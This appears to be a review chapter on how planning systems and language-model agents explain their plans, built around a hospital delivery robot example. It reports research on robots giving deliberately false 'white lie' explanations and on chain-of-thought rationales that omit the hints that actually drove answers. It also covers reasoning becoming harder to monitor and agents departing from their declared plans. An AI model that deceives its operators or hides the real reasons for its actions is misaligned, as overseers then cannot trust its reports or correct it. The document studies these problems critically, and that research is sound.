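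The analysis covered 169 people, after excluding 30 who couldn't make a valid plan in the first place and one who failed the attention checks. Of these, 83 received a text explanation. The other 86 received text plus a map of the trucks, planes and package and a diagram of what each action requires, with the errors highlighted.

| | With diagrams | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly (of 7) | 5.40 | 4.76 |
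| Repaired the plan | 69.8% | 62.7% |
| Mean time to repair it | 203 seconds | 251 seconds |

Only the difference in answers was statistically significant (p = 0.02), and the test reported for it lists 193 people, which doesn't match the 169 in the analysis. Kumar and colleagues expect that a larger study would confirm the advantage in repairs too, which is possible, but these data don't establish it. They also found 11 people who answered at least six questions correctly and still failed to repair their plan, which they attribute to slips in entering it. But an operator needs the repaired plan, and about three in ten people didn't produce one even with the diagrams. Everyone received an explanation, so the study compares formats and can't measure how much a correction itself helps.

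### How does the system know what the operator believes?

The most serious objection to model reconciliation is that computing D requires M<sub>O</sub>, which is in the operator's head. The 2017 paper assumed that the system had the operator's version, written in PDDL like its own. In the map studies the researchers supplied the faulty map, and Kumar and colleagues supplied the faulty description, but a hospital can't supply the model its nurses hold.

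One reply is to account for uncertainty about what the operator believes. Sreedharan and colleagues mark some statements in the operator's version as possible and give each a probability. With *k* such statements, there are 2<sup>k</sup> versions she might hold. The robustness of an explanation is the total probability of the versions in which it makes the plan optimal. If there is a 70% chance that the nurse thinks the lift works, saying nothing has a robustness of 0.3, and telling her about the lift has a robustness of 1.

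The program can build two versions instead of checking all 2<sup>k</sup>. In the most permissive version, every doubtful statement makes planning easier, and in the most restrictive, every doubtful statement makes it harder. If the plan works in the most restrictive version, it works in all of them. If the most permissive version has no better plan, no other version does, because any plan that works in another version also works in the most permissive one.

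An explanation that covers every possibility will often tell the operator things she already knows, which can be annoying. The system can avoid this by asking first. For example, the robot can ask the nurse, "Did you know that the lift is out of order?" She can answer in one word, and if she says yes, the robot may have nothing left to explain.

Another approach doesn't need a model of the operator's beliefs. The system collects many people's judgements about whether each step of a plan makes sense, given certain facts about the robot, and learns to predict those judgements. It then looks for the smallest set of facts that should make every step make sense once the operator is told them. This works only if the new operator resembles the people who supplied the data. The system also chooses facts for their effect on the listener, which comes close to learning what makes people happy, and Sreedharan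 and colleagues themselves warn against doing that.

A simpler approach is to assume that the operator is only missing some facts, as in the explanations of unsolvable tasks described earlier, and to give her only the facts that rule out an alternative she proposes. If she has false beliefs about the lift, those facts will still refute her proposal, but she may need further answers before she accepts that the robot's plan works.

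Language models have made it easier to start from the operator's question. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a wheelchair with a robotic arm. When the user asks why the arm can't pick up the greenish cup, a language model extracts the action and the object from the question. The system then checks whether the robot has any record of such objects, whether the action is available, whether the robot has located a green cup in the room, and whether some condition for the action is missing. It bases its answer on the first check that accounts for the question. The system doesn't need the user's whole picture of the situation because it can infer the relevant part from the question.

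The user can also correct the system. If the robot reports that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, she can say that the drawer is closed, and the system updates its records. Model reconciliation in its original form changes only the operator's picture of the situation, so it would pass the robot's mistake on to the operator.

In tests on 40 recorded situations, each run three times, the system was right every time about objects the robot had not located and 79% of the time about missing conditions. Some of the errors came from the robot's internal names. For example, the kitchen cabinet was called "ikea_bagganas", which the model sometimes took for an Ikea bag. A glossary of such names raised the 79% to 92%. A model that saw only the camera image and general background did considerably worse on every test, so much of the system's accuracy depended on the robot's own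 records. The model was a small one from 2025, and newer ones might well make fewer mistakes. One of the two graders was the same language model that had produced the answers, although it agreed closely with the human grader. Besch and colleagues have not yet tested the system with users, and it explains why a single action is unavailable, not why a whole plan is the best one.

### Explaining with falsehoods

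By definition, every correction in an explanation must agree with the system's own task. Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2017 that without this condition, the same search could produce explanations that the system has recorded as false. *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* calls these "alternative explanations" and notes that they still have all the other properties of a proper explanation.

For example, the hospital robot could falsely tell the nurse that its battery holds only 9 units. She thinks the three deliveries need 10, so the plan would look optimal to her. This explanation is as short as the true one and passes the same mathematical test. But the round really needs 12 units. She would wrongly conclude that one more unit would get the linen delivered, so nobody would call the lift engineer.

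A false explanation can also be shorter than a true one. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) describe a rescuer whose winding route makes sense only to someone who knows about several piles of rubble. The rescuer could explain the route more briefly by falsely saying that one door is blocked. They asked 147 people online whether such white lies were acceptable. One group imagined telling the lie to a human teammate, another judged a robot that told it to a human, and the third imagined telling it to a robot.

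Across all the scenarios in the survey, which included other kinds of manipulation, people tended to be clearly for or against. They were most tolerant when the robot was the one deceived, and about 60% approved of the white lie in that case. When the question added that the teammate would probably find out, approval fell, except for lies to a robot. These were opinions about an imagined rescue, and nobody had to rely on an explanation that might be false.

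Another survey question gave the explanation that two parts of the building aren't connected on the upper map, which was true but had played no part in choosing the route. Only 15% of those with a human teammate objected, and more than half approved. It seems many people will accept a true statement that justifies a plan even if the plan wasn't chosen for that reason.

A system may deceive its user for the user's benefit. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to make her eat healthily. She still ends up with a false picture of the situation, and she can't object to a decision she doesn't know about.

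When the task is readable, false statements are fairly easy to prevent, because a separate program can check each statement in an explanation against the task before the operator sees it. Omissions are harder to prevent, because a short explanation has to leave things out. The minimal explanation about the lift is true but doesn't mention that the corridor is closed, so the nurse who receives it may still send a porter that way.

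## How are formal explanations turned into conversation?

When the nurse asks why the linen is staying behind, the methods described so far return a formal object, such as {medicine, samples, linen}, a set of goals that the robot can't meet together. A program has to turn that set into a sentence. If she asks in her own words, a program also has to turn her question into a query for a solver, which is a program that computes plans or conflicts. Menus can handle the questions and fixed sentences the answers, but only for questions the designer foresaw. Language models allow a freer conversation, but they can introduce errors that are impossible with fixed sentences.

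### Templates and narration

A template is a sentence with gaps for a program to fill. Fouilhé and colleagues gave one group in their study an interface of this kind. Its answer to "Why isn't this goal met?" follows roughly this pattern:

There is a conflict between [goal] and all of these: [sets of goals].

For the hospital robot, the program would write, "There is a conflict between *deliver linen* and all of these: {*deliver medicine*, *deliver samples*}." It copies the names from the solver's output, so the sentence can't contradict that output. But the nurse may not realise that the brackets mean "both together" and may conclude that the linen conflicts with the medicine alone. The interface also lists every answer the solver returns, however many there are.

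In robot narration, a program describes a robot's plan or experience in sentences, and the main problem is choosing what to mention. Earlier systems described one plan at a time. *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) describes how to narrate the differences between two plans. In its example, a robot asked for a drink can bring either tea from the microwave or cola from the fridge. The tea plan has 6 actions and a cost of 27, and the cola plan has 8 actions and a cost of 59.

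The robot stores its knowledge as short facts, each linking two things by a relation, such as "bringing tea – has cost – tea cost". An ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations, determines which facts it can store. The robot calls one plan better than another only if it beats the other on every recorded quality: cost, duration and number of actions. If the results are mixed, it ranks neither plan higher. It couldn't rank the hospital's two best rounds, because the round with medicine and samples has a higher value than the one with medicine and linen but also uses more battery. A designer can replace the rule with one that puts value first.

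To build the narrative, the program collects facts at one of three levels of detail. The first level has only direct comparisons, such as "tea is cheaper than cola". The second adds each plan's actions and qualities, and the third adds facts about those, such as the exact costs. The program then discards facts that are true of both plans. It rephrases the rest to make the plans their subjects where possible, groups facts that share a relation, and puts the direct comparisons first. It then joins each group into a sentence with words such as "and" and "while". For the two hospital rounds, the program would omit the medicine and write that one round includes the samples while the other includes the linen. Its actual output is clumsier, as in "'bringing tea' is better plan than and is cheaper plan than 'bringing cola'."

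Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared this method with describing each plan separately, using 30 pairs of plans from three standard domains. The method used over 40% fewer facts at the second level and 70% fewer at the third. They estimated listening times from word counts, without testing any listeners. A third-level narrative would still take more than four minutes, compared with 13 for the separate descriptions. A first-level narrative would take about nine seconds, so they suggest starting there and giving more detail on request.

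Discarding shared facts keeps a narrative short, but it can remove the reason for the choice. The 10-unit battery limit applies to both hospital rounds, so the program would leave it out, even though the limit prevents the robot from taking everything.

### One question, message by message

Fouilhé and colleagues gave their other group a chat interface in which a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, handles the wording and a solver computes the answers. The model plays four roles, each with its own instructions and message history. Suppose the battery holds 10 units, the current plan covers the medicine and the samples, and the nurse asks about the linen.

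| Component | What it produces |
|---|---|
| Question suggester (language model) | Buttons such as "Can I add the linen?" |
| Nurse | "How do I get the sheets up to the ward?" |
| Question translator (language model) | Type: "how"; goal: *deliver linen* |
| Question translator (language model) | Echo: "How can *deliver linen* be achieved?" |
| Solver | Conflict: {medicine, samples, linen}; corrections: {medicine}, {samples}, {linen} |
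| Explanation translator (language model) | "The robot can take the linen if you leave out either the medicine or the samples." |

The suggester receives the goals the plan meets, the goals the user has insisted on and the questions she has already asked. Here the nurse ignores its buttons and types her own question. The question translator has to match "sheets" to the linen delivery and identify that she is asking how to get it, not whether it fits into the present plan. The echo shows her how the system interpreted the question.

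The solver works from the minimal conflicts and corrections defined earlier. For a "how" question, it keeps only the corrections that leave the requested goal in place, so it rules out dropping the linen. The explanation translator receives the conflicts as well as the corrections, because someone who asks "how" may ask "why" next. It is instructed to base its answer only on those lists. It has no information about the value of each goal, so it can tell the nurse that dropping the samples would work but not that dropping the medicine would lose more value.

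Some messages take a different route. The question translator replies directly if the nurse asks what questions she can ask, or if it can't interpret her message. It passes a follow-up such as "Can you list those again?" to the explanation translator without calling the solver. A broad question such as "Can I add anything else?" becomes a separate query for each unmet goal. If she mentions a goal that isn't in the system yet, a fourth component, the goal translator, first writes it as a formula in temporal logic.

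Half of the conversations in the study ended after one question and one answer, although the average was 4.3 turns.

### A right answer to the wrong question

The solver can answer only the query it receives. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found that the translator had identified both the type and the goal correctly in 91. In most of the errors, the translator asked for a clarification it didn't need or treated a new question as a follow-up. The second error is more serious because the language model then answers without a new computation.

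At that error rate, a participant who asked 11 questions, about the group's average, would expect one to be misread. The rate may be higher for questions that people phrase themselves. The suggester supplied 61.7% of the chat group's questions, and those are probably easier to translate because the same model wrote them using the system's own names for the goals. If the translator read every suggested question correctly, it made all nine errors on the 38 or so typed questions, an error rate of nearly one in four. Fouilhé and colleagues don't report separate error rates for suggested and typed questions.

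They switched the goal translator off for the study, so that all participants would work on the same task. The 91% therefore covers choosing from a fixed list of goals, which is easier than writing a new one. Suppose the nurse adds the rule "medicine before samples". The goal translator might write

¬delivered(samples) U delivered(medicine),

where U stands for "until". In this logic, "until" requires the second event to happen at some point, so the formula makes the medicine delivery compulsory. The nurse may only have meant that the medicine should go first if the robot takes both. She then tries to send the samples and the linen without the medicine, which needs 8 units and breaks no rule of hers. The solver reports that the samples, the linen and the ordering rule conflict, because all three deliveries would need 12 units. That is a correct answer about a rule she never intended.

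The echo might not reveal the mistake, because "The samples are not delivered until the medicine is delivered" fits both readings in ordinary English. The model also writes the echo in the same response as the formula, so nothing guarantees that they match. Generating the echo from the formula with a template would prevent a mismatch, but the sentence could still be ambiguous. It would be safer to ask her about a case where the readings differ, such as "Can the robot take the samples if it isn't taking the medicine?"

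Summarising the solver's answer can also introduce errors. Fouilhé and colleagues treated the correctness of summarised explanations as outside the scope of their paper, although the main task had 224 conflicts to summarise. With 7 units of battery, for example, a nurse who wants samples, medicine and linen delivered has to drop either the samples or both of the other deliveries. The summary "drop the samples or the medicine" would sound reasonable and mention only goals from the solver's lists. But if she dropped only the medicine, the samples and the linen would still need 8 units. A program could catch this particular error by checking each suggested change against the list of corrections before the nurse sees it.

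### Errors that remain with newer models

A newer language model reduces some of these risks but doesn't remove them, as a system presented in June 2026 shows. In *A Natural Language Copilot for Interactive Plan Space Exploration*, Horn and Gnad connected ChatGPT-5.4 to PlanPilot, a tool that lets users require or forbid actions and see how many plans remain. Their system, PlanCopilot, has a fixed list of commands to send to the tool for each common question, so two wordings of the same question should lead to the same computation.

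Ten people who had never used PlanPilot worked through 12 analysis tasks with each of its two versions, chat and typed commands. They solved all 12 in an average of 16 minutes with chat, compared with an average of 9.5 in 45 minutes with typed commands. Both versions used the same tool and output format, so the difference reflects the language layer.

Horn and Gnad intended the recipes to let only the language model's wording vary, but the model also made errors in content. It once reported a number that didn't match the tool's output. When users asked for the choice that left the most plans open, it sometimes picked another one. When one participant switched to German, it confused lifting a requirement with imposing a ban. In the hospital, that would turn "the linen no longer has to go" into "the linen must not go". Horn and Gnad describe these errors as rare and say that a follow-up question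 could correct them, but users have to notice an error before they can ask about it. They propose repeating important queries and copying the tool's figures exactly into the answer, which would bring back a template for the most important parts.

In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate their assistant's answers were. The assistant explains plans for a simulated rover, modelled on NASA's VIPER, that has about 24 hours to drill at three sites and reach an exit. The rover's speed is uncertain, so the planner reports a range of finishing times. A scientist can ask what would happen if the rover visited the sites in another order, and the assistant reruns the planner with that order. It can also simulate a plan many times to estimate the risk of running late. Its instructions forbid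 technical terms from the search algorithm and require every factual claim to come from a tool's result or the user's question.

Ho and colleagues found that 90.9% of the assistant's responses were faithful to the planner's outputs, nearly 65% better than the same model achieved without tools. A response counted as faithful if it agreed with those outputs, whether or not it gave the real reason for the plan. The comparison is good evidence for connecting the model to a planner. Horn and Gnad say their own study lacks such a comparison. But about one response in 11 was still unfaithful, even though the model had access to the planner's results and was instructed to use them.

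### Is the solver still necessary?

Fouilhé and colleagues justify using the solver by arguing that language models can't reliably do complex planning on their own. Horn and Gnad give the same reason, based mainly on studies from 2023. However, Fouilhé and colleagues cite a paper whose main result is now evidence against this. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in eight standard domains and gave them to language models without tools and to conventional planners. A validator checked every plan. In a second test, they replaced all the names with random strings so that the models could not rely on the meaning of words such as "truck".

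| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The argument from inability was sound for GPT-4.1-mini, the model that Fouilhé and colleagues used, because that model is a smaller version of one that solved only 20 tasks. As a general claim about language models, the argument is out of date, because the best model in the table beat the winner of the 2023 planning competition, and developers have released stronger models since. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the domains from their structure despite the random names. But in the four it never recognised, it still solved 134 tasks, compared with 141 with normal names.

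Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in one domain but only 16 of 45 in another, about planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34. The benchmark also accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the best one. They add that these planners often need only seconds on one processor core, while the language models need large clusters of graphics processors. Seipp similarly argued, in an invited talk at the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, that using a language model as the planner is still rarely the best choice. He said it is faster and cheaper to have one build parts of a planner.

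A separate argument for the solver is that people can check its answers, and this doesn't depend on how well language models plan. For plans themselves, the argument is weak. A validator can run through a plan action by action, whoever wrote it, so a hospital could let a language model propose the robot's round and reject any invalid one. (Whether the model's own account of its plan is true is a different matter; see "Does a language model's stated rationale give the real reason for its plan?")

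The argument is much stronger for conflicts, because a conflict means that no plan exists. To confirm that the three deliveries form a minimal conflict, the nurse needs a valid plan for each pair and a proof that no plan includes all three. A language model can write the three plans, and a validator can check them. But if the model finds no plan for all three deliveries, one may still exist. A solver can prove that none exists by searching every possibility. The benchmark of Corrêa and colleagues counts the plans that models find, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can detect when no plan exists.

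A language model can sometimes write the proof as well. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write a heuristic, a program that estimates the remaining cost of reaching the goal, for each of 13 domains. A standard search algorithm is certain to return the best plan if the heuristic never overestimates. The model therefore had to prove two properties that together rule out overestimates: the estimate is zero at the goal, and it never falls by more than an action's cost when the robot takes that action. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, verified the proofs. The planner then solved 281 of 900 competition tasks without further help from the language model, while Scorpion, a leading planner for optimal plans, solved 221.

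These proofs certify that a plan is optimal, but not that a task is unsolvable, so LeanPlan can prove that no shorter plan exists but can't confirm conflicts in general. It could confirm conflicts caused by a limit on total cost, by proving that even the lowest-cost plan for all the goals exceeds the limit. The hospital's conflict is of this kind, but LeanPlan can't yet prove it from the battery figures because it accepts only tasks in which every action has the same cost.

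## Does a language model's stated rationale give the real reason for its plan?

When a solver finds that three deliveries conflict, anyone who has the planning task can check that finding, no matter who explains it. The reasons given by a language-model agent (a language model that can use tools and take actions) cannot be checked this way. The agent generates both its plan and its rationale one piece of text at a time, based on the text so far. It has no separate model of the decision that a nurse could consult to find out why the linen was left behind.

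A validator can still check whether the plan is valid, but this doesn't show why the agent chose it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) describes a strict version of this check, in which the agent can't see the planning task and the run ends at the first action whose preconditions don't hold.

A true rationale may not give the real reason for a plan. The agent may correctly write that the battery is too small for all three deliveries when it actually chose the plan by copying yesterday's round. In that case, it would leave the linen behind even with a 12-unit battery.

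Many researchers treat a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer, as an explanation of how it decides. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 17 of 27 recent papers on autonomous systems that used chain of thought presented it as a way to interpret the model. Whether this is justified depends on three questions. Is the rationale an accurate account of what determined the plan? Does the agent follow the plan? Can a reader predict from the rationale what the agent would do in a changed situation?

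### Planting a hint

Nobody can look up the real reason for a model's answer, so researchers introduce one. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to their prompts, such as a suggested answer. According to the forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they compared similar cases that differed in such a feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

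The later version of the test is easy to apply to the hospital robot. A researcher asks an agent for a plan and gets medicine and samples. She then asks again with one extra line in the prompt: "In an earlier conversation, you chose medicine and linen." If the agent now proposes medicine and linen, the extra line probably caused the change. A rationale that mentions the line passes the test. One that says only that linen is quick to deliver fails it. The faithfulness rate is

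(cases where the hint changed the answer and the reasoning acknowledges it) / (cases where the hint changed the answer).

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. It used six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that an explanation is complete.

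Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relationship to model size. It also depended on the kind of hint.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged |
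|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The two hints with the lowest rates resemble ordinary events in planning. An agent that revises a plan with an operator has its own earlier plans and the operator's opinions in its context. If she mentions that she expects the linen to go, the agent may add it to the plan and write a rationale about battery use. She could then mistake the agent's repetition of her opinion for independent support.

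The percentages are less reliable than the pattern. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that blunter hints, changes to the model and more lenient judging may explain the difference. A second way of judging the same responses raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Even so, the best model in Young's study left out the hint in about one case in ten. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, so they provide only indirect evidence about plans.

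What the operator learns also depends on which text they read. Reasoning models write a "thinking" text first and then an answer for the user. In a rougher keyword count, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that, in cases where a hint had influenced the model, the model acknowledged the hint only in the thinking text 55.4% of the time and in neither text 11.8% of the time. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two-thirds of these cases.

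*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the inference from these results. It argues that a rationale can leave out a hint without being unfaithful, because a model's internal computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step story. An incomplete account can still be accurate, and people also mention only one or two causes when they explain something. This is a fair defence of omissions in general, but it works less well for the hint, which is the only difference between the two prompts. An operator who asks "Why medicine and linen now, when it was medicine and samples before?" needs to know the factor that the rationale omits.

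### Reasoning that the model has to write down

A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything about it, because the hint takes no working out. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that this makes the hint test a poor guide to more complex reasoning. METR suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than a report. A model that can't do a task without the scratchpad has to write the important steps on it.

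To test this, METR collected maths problems that each model had failed ten times out of ten, then gave the models clues to the answers. The 131 clues ranged from trivial to complicated. One was an email that described a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta and mentioned that adding 4 to its solution gave the target answer. METR also measured how well each model could interpret each clue without writing out any reasoning.

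METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful because the steps are there, even though the model invented the dream. By Anthropic's stricter standard, which requires the model to mention the clue, the models were unreliable even on complex clues.

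For someone supervising an agent, the looser standard may be enough. METR gave another model the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. That model detected 99.3% of the runs that had relied on a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that hadn't. The main limitation is that METR used what it calls a rather unnatural prompt, because without it the models being tested often ignored the clues. A model might write less about a clue it used unprompted.

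For planning, METR's result suggests that an operator can learn more about some parts of a plan than others from the model's written reasoning. Scheduling 40 deliveries with several deadlines may take a lot of reasoning, which should then appear in the text. Choosing between two nearly equal schedules because the operator seemed to prefer one doesn't take any, so the text may not mention that reason.

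The boundary between the two kinds of task also moves as models improve. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. The hospital round has only eight possible combinations of deliveries, so a current model probably doesn't need to write anything to choose one. METR's result, from 2025 models, therefore gives little reason to trust a rationale for such a simple plan.

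AISI studies this question as part of monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

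### Does the agent do what its plan says?

A conventional robot carries out the actions listed in its plan, but a language-model agent usually chooses each action as it goes, and the plan is only part of the text it works from. The agent may therefore act differently from the plan that an operator approved.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans for household, web-browsing and software tasks and then carry them out one step at a time. They counted a run as keeping to its plan if every step they could check happened in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. The share of runs that did so ranged from 12% for one model on software repairs to 68% for another on a web-browsing benchmark. Models kept to longer plans less often. On a second web benchmark, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 39% of its plans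 with four or five steps, but only 10% of those with eight to ten.

Some of these departures may have been sensible, just as a robot should change its route if the lift is out of order. The measure is also strict, because one missing step counts the same as abandoning the plan. But agents did better when Oota and colleagues replaced the general step-by-step loop with programs that enforced the declared type of plan. Their success rate rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the software tasks. Keeping to a plan may explain only part of the household gain, because the best method there also carried out several candidate plans and selected the most promising result.

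Even when an agent's actions match its plan, the plan may not be what produced them. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs in which agents built on four models tried to fix bugs in software. Their standard instructions contained a plan with four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code and check the fix. The researchers scored compliance as

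PC = (coverage × order × fidelity)<sup>1/3</sup>.

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share it first reached in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that aren't in the plan. An agent that wrote its test before looking for the code, but otherwise followed the plan, would score 1 for coverage, 0.75 for order and 1 for fidelity, which gives a compliance of 0.91.

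When Liu and colleagues removed the plan altogether, the agents still followed much of it, apparently out of habits acquired in training. Two models kept reproducing bugs after the researchers deleted that phase from the plan. One of them, Devstral-small, also kept reproducing bugs before the fix when the instructions moved that phase after it. A high compliance score can therefore mean that the plan happens to match the model's habits.

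All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, and repeating it every five steps raised their success rates. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents accumulate after it. An incomplete plan hurt performance more than having no plan, so a bad plan can make an agent perform worse even if the agent follows it imperfectly.

A cleaner way to measure a plan's influence is to change what it says. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, used tasks such as customer service in which an agent could look up two useful records, A and B, in either order. They gave it a plan that put A first, an otherwise identical plan that put B first, or no plan. In the retail tasks, one model looked up A first with these frequencies:

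| Plan | A first |
|---|---|
| A before B | 90.9% |
| None | 84.9% |
| B before A | 0.3% |

Removing the first plan changes the result by only 6 points, which makes the plan look almost irrelevant. Replacing it with the opposite plan changes the result by 90.6 points. The larger effect is the sum of two steps, from the A plan to no plan and from no plan to the B plan:

90.6 = 6.0 + 84.6.

The model usually looked up A first anyway, so telling it to do so made little difference. Across all tasks and both models in this experiment, swapping the plans changed how often the model looked up A first by 67 to 99 points.

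Such a default can have a trivial cause. When Li and colleagues reversed the order of the records in a further experiment, the same model's rate of choosing A without a plan fell from 96.7% to zero. A faithful rationale for that choice would be that A was at the top of the list. It would be false to claim that A was more relevant to the customer's request, though that might sound better.

These results are compatible if a plan strongly influences the next decision but has less influence on later ones. Li and colleagues measured a single early choice that the plan explicitly settled, whereas Oota and colleagues followed whole runs. The plan's control over that early choice also didn't reliably improve the outcome. On whole tasks, the agents' success rates with a plan ranged from 19.4 percentage points lower to 8.3 points higher than without one, and most of the differences could have been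 due to chance.

*Plans Fade Fast* (2026) describes a way to test whether a plan influences the model's internal state. The researchers ask an agent for a plan, record the rest of its run, and then replay the same run with the plan deleted. If the model's internal state before a later action is the same in both versions, the plan no longer makes a difference at that point. But deleting the plan may not remove every trace of it, because the agent's later notes may repeat parts of it. A difference could also come from the extra text itself, and ruling that out would require a comparison with filler of the same length.

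### Can a reader predict what the agent would do?

An operator who works with an agent every day wants to predict its future plans as well as understand its current one. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed judging an explanation by how well it helps people predict the model's answers to related questions, which they call counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say "yes" about penguins too. If it says "no", it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled the reader about how it answers. Chen and colleagues found that the explanations of the models they tested often led to wrong predictions, and that more plausible explanations did not lead to more accurate ones.

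If the hospital robot's rationale is "the battery is too small for all three", the nurse will expect it to deliver the linen when it has a 12-unit battery. The rationale "the linen isn't urgent" gives her no reason to expect that.

A rationale deserves credit only for what it adds, because a reader can often guess the next answer without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compare the accuracy of predictions with and without the explanation:

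gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the nurse predicts 80 of 100 new plans correctly without rationales and 85 with them, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, which means she makes a quarter fewer errors with the rationales.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave a company. For each question, they took a similar case from the same data, differing in one or two features, and had five other language models predict the tested model's answer to it. The tested model's explanation of its original answer removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, depending on which model was tested. These explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some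 knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

This is the best evidence that rationales can be useful without being complete, but it also shows that they can mislead. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations caused all five predictors to get the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle that one should not intervene when the same number of people would die either way. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Swerving violated the stated principle, so something else, probably the victims' sex, determined at least one of the answers.

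The questions in this study had two possible answers and a short list of features, and the readers were language models. Plans are more open-ended. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that an explanation of a news summary may let a reader predict that the next summary will mention the key event, but not its exact wording. Similarly, a nurse might predict whether the linen will be in the next round, but not every turn on the robot's route. (For how people respond to the plans that agents show them, see "Do explanations help people catch a bad plan?")

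Written reasoning can also miss the causes of a model's odd behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent search real conversations for such behaviour and find its causes by editing the prompts. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The agent traced the mistake to the function's parameter names, "max" and "min". When it renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

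In reasoning models, Karvonen and colleagues found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict, even from the visible chain of thought. They also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. None helped another AI predict which edits would change the model's behaviour better than it could from the conversation alone. Training a model on the results of such experiments improved its predictions about itself, including in the hint test. Training it to explain its behaviour in its own words had mixed results.

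An operator who can rerun the agent can change the battery to 12 units and see whether the linen appears in the plan, instead of relying on predictions. This is much like a planner computing a relaxation. Since a language model may give different answers to the same prompt, she needs to run each version several times. Karvonen and colleagues used 30 responses per prompt and 5 to 15 edits per investigation, at a total cost of about one or two dollars. That is affordable for a round the robot makes every day. However, the test can show the influence only of facts that somebody thinks to change.

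## Do explanations help people understand a plan and choose a better one?

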